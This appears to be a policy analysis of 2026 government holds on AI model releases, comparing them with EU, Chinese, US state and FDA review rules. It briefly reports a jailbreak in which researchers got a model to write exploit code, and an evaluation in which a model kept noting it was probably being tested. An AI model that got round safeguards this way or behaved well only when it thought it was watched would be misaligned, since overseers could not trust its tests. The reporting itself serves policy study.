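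At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover.

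Lutnick gave legal grounds but no specific facts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the grounds as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Anthropic learned informally that officials had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

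Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong reason to play the problem down. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

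Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

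The legal tool was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new, as was treating use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to cover remote access.

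These letters also get less scrutiny inside the government than licences do. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve these letters.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide. An ordinary applicant would expect to know all of this before filing.

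Lutnick let Mythos return on June 26, but only for organisations on an approved list, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and all of it went beyond fixing one jailbreak. Anthropic had good reason to offer concessions, like an applicant who will be refused by default.

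The Fable order is more accurately described as an open restriction with badly explained reasons than as a hidden veto. Anthropic knew the general complaint on the first day, answered it and was back on the market in under three weeks. The order still had some features of a hidden veto. Lutnick never formally refused anything, and Anthropic lost its American customers only because it couldn't separate them from the foreign ones.

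### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a few government-approved partners. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

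OpenAI agreed. The preview began the next day with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* found it unclear what a customer had to do to qualify.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It also reported that the model had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. Under OpenAI's own rules, GPT-5.6 did not reach the most dangerous category. The company accepted that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

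CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies. The model went on general release on July 9.

The denial was formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it's hard to see the request as purely voluntary when it came two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. OpenAI said it had received a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. EPA's voluntary suspensions in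 chemical reviews raise the same doubt.

If the official's denial is accurate and the government decided nothing, it doesn't have to give anyone reasons, and OpenAI had no decision to challenge. An applicant who withdraws a request for a state water certificate is in a similar position.

### A framework few people have read

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework required by the order was final and that companies would meet to discuss it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

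Officials showed the review framework to selected technology companies that month. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they generally left out smaller companies and developers of open-source models. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenched the biggest developers. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered or who had access to it.

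The government has a reason to keep the threshold itself secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below it, and Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, has warned that companies might try to game such benchmarks. But this doesn't justify withholding the rest. Publishing a time limit, a list of required documents or the name of the deciding official would give a hacker nothing useful.

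Large developers have read the rules, so they can prepare the right tests before they apply. Few small companies may have a model powerful enough for the framework to matter, but one that did would start at a disadvantage. The established firms' advantage is not evidence of regulatory capture, because nothing so far shows that they asked for the secrecy.

Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the same weeks as US officials. If British testers had to wait for American testers to finish, the total review time would grow, even if each review met its own time limit.

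OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in July that the release of the company's next model would be "much smoother." Without the framework, outsiders have no timetable for judging how later releases fared.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord contained four voluntary steps. The companies agreed, among other things, to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and form a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law.

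The steps had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

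The accord doesn't delay any release. Its dates apply to the companies rather than to a reviewer, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive its first report years later without breaking its promise. The accord states no penalty for missing the dates, so they barely count as deadlines, though a company that missed one would probably face bad publicity.

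### Standards, clocks and appeals

The table applies the same questions to each episode.

| Episode | Published standard | Clock | If time runs out | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May draft, never signed | No, classified threshold | 90 days | Developer may release | Not reported | Not reported |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, classified threshold | Up to 30 days | Developer may release | Not required | No right created |
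| Fable and Mythos controls | None | None | Models stay restricted | Legal grounds, no specific facts | None specific to the order; a customer sued |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None | None | Developer may release, on paper | None published | No formal decision to appeal |
| August framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| September accord | Companies set their own | For companies only | No stated penalty | Does not apply | Does not apply |

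As written, the executive order creates a notice system in which a developer can go ahead if the government does not respond. In June, however, government inaction held developers back. Fable would have stayed offline until Lutnick acted, and OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied.

The customer in the table is Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had been using Fable. It asked a court to throw out the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The restriction lasted only 18 days, so even a fast court would have struggled to help. An appeal against a short hold would need to be decided within days.

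The two holds show that the government can stop a release without a licensing law. But two cases, a few weeks apart and under one administration, are too few to estimate how long a typical hold will last or how often one will happen. The second hold also wasn't independent of the first, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Both models were eventually released, but if a developer delayed or dropped a model after a private call from an official, there might be no public record, just as permit data omit abandoned projects.

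### Lost speed

Sacks thought the holds went against the president's strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A hold slows American developers but not Chinese ones. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If that's right, an attacker could use a Chinese model while American defenders waited for a better one to clear review. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, added that much of the industry's progress had come from developers quickly overtaking one another.

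This argument is persuasive about Amazon's jailbreak if Anthropic is right that a Chinese model could do the same thing, but it is weaker against holds in general. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If that is true, keeping it from the public denied attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. No one has shown, either, that a delay of two or three weeks changed the position of US developers relative to Chinese ones.

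### Preapproval without a rulebook

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that its voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Ball took the two holds as proof. He had earlier joined Frazier in calling for a period of testing before release, but he complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass, including, he thought, the administration.

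The events of June support that complaint. The FDA can turn away a drug application over a missing form, but it publishes a list of the forms it requires. It is more doubtful that the order created the system Ball describes, because Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law that he could have used without the order.

Conner objects in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president who controls releases in secret could use that power to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or to hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. He adds that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk.

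The abuses Conner describes are hypothetical. OpenAI also faced a hold, even though it had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department. That counts against the idea that the government was simply punishing an enemy, although it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that the public has no way to find out. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model.

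### The case for an orderly process

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft as about the mildest step the government could take. They acknowledged its drawbacks: participants would release models later than rivals who stayed out, officials could favour some companies when choosing trusted partners, and a voluntary programme might become the template for a compulsory one. They thought these drawbacks were acceptable because the government would otherwise have to improvise under pressure once something went wrong. Their article appeared on May 26, and Lutnick sent his letter 17 days later.

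The prediction was good, but the letter also shows the limits of their remedy. Trump had signed the order by then, and Anthropic had let the government test Fable before its release. The two sides still had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. One source told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. The government would need to check such scores itself, since the companies proposing the scale would benefit from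 low ones.

### Whether a few weeks is a small price

Some people closer to the process thought the delays were acceptable. Altman called the talks with the government "very productive" and said testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick". Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, thought the country should never have been in this position, but that the administration's effort was now right for both sides. Although a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, it can't undo an attack already carried out with it. A hold also gives trusted partners time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

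A developer probably loses little from so short a wait. If a model's value halves every six months, as in the earlier illustration, a 13-day delay reduces it by about 5 percent and a 19-day delay by about 7 percent. The full 30 days in the executive order would reduce it by 11 percent, and the 90 days in the May draft by 29 percent. In Anthropic's case, the calculation leaves out the disruption of withdrawing a product that customers had already started using, and the effect on organisations that had been using Mythos to defend their systems and lost it for two weeks.

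What the public gained in return is less clear. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a technique that, according to the company, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, and it makes Fable more likely to refuse harmless work. OpenAI may have fixed something more important. Altman said the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials, but he didn't say what they were.

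## Documents and time limits in AI laws and testing agreements

When the US government held back two AI models in June 2026, it had not published a checklist or a timetable. AI rules in Europe, China and three US states set out what a developer must file and when. Most of them only require documentation, so the developer can release its model without waiting for an answer. China's filing system is the main exception.

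The table shows the rules as of December 2026. It also includes an FDA procedure for medical devices, because that procedure avoids a new review for every update.

| Rule | What the company files | When | Regulator's deadline | If the regulator is silent | Who sees the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | Safety report | By market launch, with a short allowance for lateness | None | Launch goes ahead | EU's AI Office |
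| EU high-risk systems | Technical file, declaration of conformity | Before sale, from December 2027 | None | Self-assessed systems go on sale, others wait for an assessor | Authorities on request |
| China, generative AI services | Security assessment, filing papers | Before public launch | 30 working days once papers are complete | Service stays off the market | Regulators; public list of names |
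| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model report, incident reports | Model report by release | No decision on the model | Release goes ahead | Public, with redactions; state sees incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration, safety framework, incident reports | From January 2027 | No decision on the model | Release goes ahead | Framework public; state sees incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly audit | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | No decision on the model | Release goes ahead | Framework public; state sees incidents |
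| FDA change plan | Plan for future updates | With the device application | Same as for the device | Device stays off the market | FDA; public summary |

### Europe's safety report

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can comply by following a code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a safety report by the time it puts such a model on the market.

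The report has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It also covers the access that outside evaluators received and the developer's tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But the AI Office doesn't approve the report. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and promises not to proceed if they aren't.

A developer can even send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must include the developer's reasons for going ahead, but not the full test results or the description of the safeguards. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence. Under the FDA's completeness check, by contrast, a drug review can't start until the evidence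 has arrived.

The good-faith condition gives the AI Office only a little power over timing, because developers have to write the report anyway. If the Office doubts a developer's good faith, it can refuse the extra time, and the developer then has to finish the report before launch.

The Commission's enforcement powers matter more. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. If it sent a developer 40 questions one week before a launch, the developer could legally go ahead but might wait rather than risk a recall. No deadline would limit how long the questioning lasted. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

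If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, it must redo the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's requirements far beyond current industry practice.

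The code offers lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model can't score higher than the older one on relevant tests of ability, apart from minor increases. This helps developers release smaller or cheaper versions, but not new flagship models.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to a draft of the code on the grounds that assessing compliance every six months would divert safety researchers to redundant paperwork. The final code requires developers to assess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something important changes. It keeps the six-monthly update for the most capable models, which seems reasonable if their abilities have changed in the meantime.

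### High-risk systems and late standards

The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Most providers can do this themselves. They compile a technical file, sign a declaration and enter the system in an EU database.

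An outside assessor, known as a notified body, must certify some biometric systems, as well as AI built into products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider can't sell the system without this certificate, and the Act gives the notified body no deadline. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give reasons and the provider can appeal, but a delay leaves the provider with no decision to appeal.

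Late technical standards could have made this worse. The maker of a biometric system can assess the system itself only if it has followed the official European standards or an approved substitute. If neither exists, a notified body, which is an outside assessor, must do it. Europe's standards organisations missed their 2025 target for writing the standards, which could have left companies waiting for outside assessments.

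The EU postponed the rules instead. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Companies avoid the queue, but job applicants and others wait another 16 months for the protections.

### China's filing system

China calls its procedure *bei'an*, or record filing. Chinese law distinguishes this from a licence, but in practice it works much like one. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that providers must file if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

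A provider has to assess the security of its service before filing. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions about the content the model generates. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. A company can test its model against these targets before filing, though it may find them hard to meet or object to the political censorship that some of them serve.

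Companies that only connect their product to a model already on file go through a simpler local registration. *企业AI备案了吗* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), by the Chinese lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026), describes a company that assumed it needed neither to file nor to register because its supplier had filed the model. Local inspectors disagreed and told it to comply.

The totals have risen quickly. The figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, the two lawyers, and CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

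| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

CAC added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. The system doesn't stop Chinese companies from launching AI services in large numbers. But these totals, like the permit data, leave out companies that are still waiting or have given up.

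The generative AI rules refer to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give regulators 30 working days, or about six weeks, to accept a filing once the papers are complete. If papers are missing, the regulator has the same period to tell the company and explain why. Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that they had cut the average wait from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Even the shorter average exceeds the 30-day limit, and the security assessment and rounds of corrections probably account for much of the difference.

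Some of the improvement may also arise because the official figure, as with US environmental reviews, leaves out work done before the formal start. Beijing has set up four service stations that check a company's papers before it formally applies, and the city's internet office credits them with greatly shortening the process (千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026)). These checks could still help, since a company that learns early about a missing document can fix it early.

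The city plans to let the stations handle registrations themselves on a trial basis. It will judge the stations each year partly on how many products they register. That would give them a reason to approve products, much as a reviewer has when only approvals count towards a target. To guard against this, the city will spot-check the products they review.

Apple's experience in China shows how hard it is to tell who caused a delay. Its AI service was one of seven for phones that CAC announced as filed on July 15, 2026. An industry source quoted in *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026) cautioned that a filed service isn't necessarily open to users. Three months later, Apple's system still hadn't reached mainland China, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026). Apple was building the Chinese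 version with Alibaba's models, and reportedly with a search feature from Baidu, so regulators may have caused only part of the delay.

A company that launches without filing risks enforcement action. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products, though for many kinds of violation besides failing to file. App stores must also check that a service complies before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A delay in getting a filing number can therefore cut a company off from its main route to customers, even if no official has refused it permission.

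### State laws without a permission step

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have built their AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's law allows 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*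 (2026). Such a fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so it would hardly stop a company from releasing a valuable model.

A developer can create a delay for itself under SB 53, because the state can also seek penalties when a developer breaks its own framework. If the framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, a developer that launches after two weeks has broken the law, even though no law required the four weeks. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to promise as little as possible.

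Much depends on how California carries out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still to be made. SB 53 contains no completeness check. It would have one if officials could reject a framework as too vague and the developer couldn't release a model until they accepted it. New York's registration requirement would raise the same problem only if the state could delay a registration and bar the company from releasing models in the meantime.

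Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits don't delay the release of any particular model. Their findings may also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends continuous monitoring, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

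Audits could still cause delay if they became a condition of doing business. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also say the supply of auditors must grow rapidly. If the requirement took effect before there were enough auditors, developers would have to queue for them, and small developers would probably wait longest.

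### Approving updates in advance

A three-month review is much more burdensome for a product that changes every month than for one that stays the same for ten years. FDA has tackled this problem for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a company's application can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes updates the company expects to make later.

In its December 2024 guidance, FDA asks for a plan that describes each intended change to a device, gives a protocol for developing and testing it, and assesses its benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the device along with the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol.

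Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software every three months and release the new version only if it still catches 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. FDA's usual goal for the most common type of device review is 90 days, so if FDA reviewed each update separately, one would almost always be under review. With the plan, FDA reviews the test once. The company would still need a new application to make the software flag possible tumours, because a plan can't change what the device is for.

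The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the provider specified a change in its first conformity assessment, the change doesn't trigger a new assessment.

China's rules are less clear about changes to a model. According to the two lawyers, changing a model's instructions or connecting it to a company's documents doesn't normally require a new filing, but substantial retraining may. No published rule sets the dividing line. The lawyers suggest considering whether the model's internal parameters changed, whether its abilities changed materially and whether the company now controls the model independently. Without a clearer rule, a company may file unnecessarily, or skip a required filing and have to take its product down.

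A change plan covers only what a company can describe and test for in advance. It would suit a new safety filter better than a new flagship model, whose developer may discover some of its abilities only after training it. The plan also adds work to the first review, since the FDA must judge the protocol as well as the device.

### How long outside testers get

Developers often let outside groups test a model before its release, but the developer usually controls the timing. Brundage and colleagues found that access to non-public information typically depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence what a test covers and whether anyone publishes the results. A tester who runs out of time is in a similar position to a regulator facing approval by default.

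The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. The 30-day limit in the US executive order of June 2026 allows slightly more time. The code also says evaluators should get enough computing power and staff support and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Known cases have often fallen short of the code's recommendations.

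CAISI ran its extra tests of GPT-5.6 during the 13-day preview in June and July 2026. That period contained fewer than ten business days, though CAISI may also have worked on the model earlier.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes a shorter testing period. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received an early version on January 24 and a second on January 26. The model went on sale on February 5. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Apollo concluded that useful experiments would take much longer and declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

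In April 2025 METR, another independent evaluator, had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It cautioned that the models might be capable of more than it had found, because its testing was relatively quick and used only simple software to help them act as agents. The Financial Times reported that month that some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

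These cases don't establish a steady decline, because the testers were doing different jobs, and better tools may let a tester learn more in a week than was possible in 2022. But better tools hadn't solved Apollo's problem. When a model recognises that it is being tested, testers need new experiments, which take time to design.

Developers have reasons to limit access. A version without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, and an unreleased model is a valuable secret. The submission in the German lobbying register also argued that the draft EU code's demands for time, computing power and largely unrestricted access went far beyond the norms of a young field, and that the code should recognise several ways of using outside assessments.

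The final code normally requires outside testing but exempts a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for instance by holding a public call for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The search and the test together would take about eight weeks if the developer began looking only when the model was ready, but it could avoid most of that wait by starting during training.

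## Whether the drug and permit evidence applies to AI

Outside testers get so little time partly because AI developers rarely have to wait for them. Most of the evidence on deadlines and incomplete files comes from the drug and building industries, where companies do have to wait for reviewers. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on how closely a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) resembles a drug or a building.

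Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. The product is well defined and made by a known company, its dangers are mostly familiar, and the regulator can see that the company has run the tests. They doubt that AI meets these conditions yet, but think it might later.

### Where the drug model fits poorly

A drug's molecule is the same in every pill, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But an AI model's developer or a customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. A regulator then has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. Counting every update as a new model would send each one back for review, while a looser rule would let a developer make a large change under an old approval.

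Uncertainty about harm is a bigger problem. Researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, so reviewers know what to look for. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms from AI, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare the usual AI tests, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, with the financial stress tests run before 2008, which didn't allow for a severe enough fall in house prices. In Carpenter's stopping model, waiting is worthwhile because evidence about a known danger builds up, but a reviewer who tests for the wrong danger could wait for months and learn little.

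The harm from a drug also falls mainly on the people who take it, while an AI model can harm people who have never used it. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and misuse it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval even for a large training run. A model built abroad under looser rules could do as much damage as a domestic one, which limits what one country's review can achieve. However, large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice them, which would help a regulator find unreported ones.

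### What carries over

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's own system took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government act only after a product was on sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Regulators could similarly use registration and incident reports for AI to learn which dangers to measure before getting a veto. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the main objection, that the worst harms may be hard to recover from, so a government that learns from experience could learn too late.

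Drug companies try to keep FDA's trust because they will need its approval for later products. This incentive should carry over well to AI, since a developer that releases several models a year would face the same reviewers again within months.

The evidence on review clocks should also apply fairly well to AI, because it concerns how review offices and applicants behave rather than what is being reviewed. A reviewer can gain 80 days by asking a late question whether the application is for a dam or an AI model. The sizes of the effects may not carry over, and they would be hard to measure for AI. The 2012 study of drug deadlines compared the safety of 337 drugs, and at two frontier models a month, it would take 14 years to collect as many models.

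### Short lives, internal use and irreversible harm

AI models go out of date much faster than drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". At that rate, a three-month hold takes up 20 to 30 percent of a model's commercial life, compared with about 2 percent for a drug with 12 years of protected sales.

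This overstates the loss from a hold that applies to every developer. If they all wait three months, each model's replacement also arrives three months later, so the model still gets its full time on sale. A developer loses most when its rivals don't have to wait.

A developer can also use its own model while the release is on hold. A company can't use an unapproved heart drug to invent the next one, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Internal use therefore offsets some of the sales a developer loses during a hold. Holding the release also doesn't reduce the risk of accidents inside the company, and it widens the gap between what the developer can do and what everyone else can.

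Waiting is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits a month but has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a month of testing would catch half of all dangerous models. If the developer could switch the model off in time to limit the damage to $50 billion, waiting a month would prevent $250 million in damage on average, which is less than the $1 billion in lost benefits. If the damage were permanent and came to $1 trillion, the same wait would prevent $5 billion in damage on average.

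The saving comes entirely from the testing, so a month in a queue would save nothing. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die waiting for a better diagnosis.

### Arguments over licensing

The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company still needs its permission. Fines are a weak substitute, since large technology companies can budget for them. AI Now also values review for the knowledge it produces. Drug companies had less reason to study how their products worked before the FDA required evidence. AI Now says an FDA-style approach promises "greater regulatory friction", which would make companies check their systems before release, but it also warns of box-ticking and regulatory capture.

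The institute doesn't endorse a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms are too varied to list in advance. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at how regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson also want to regulate particular uses, but they oppose a general licence. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), they argue that AI in policing and AI in music need different expertise, much of which existing agencies already have. They expect established developers to help write the rules in ways that burden their rivals. They also argue that many required audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them, and that formal sign-off would create "several veto points" for opponents of AI. The lawsuits over pipelines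 and wind farms suggest that the worry about veto points is realistic.

The idea of an FDA for AI returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe". The 2026 essay, written as a sequel to the 2023 one, responds with the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first one three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay favors voluntary testing, with early access for people who defend computer systems.

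Delays like that are a strong argument against slow review but a weaker one against review itself, because the FDA reviewed drugs much faster after 1992 and could still reject them.

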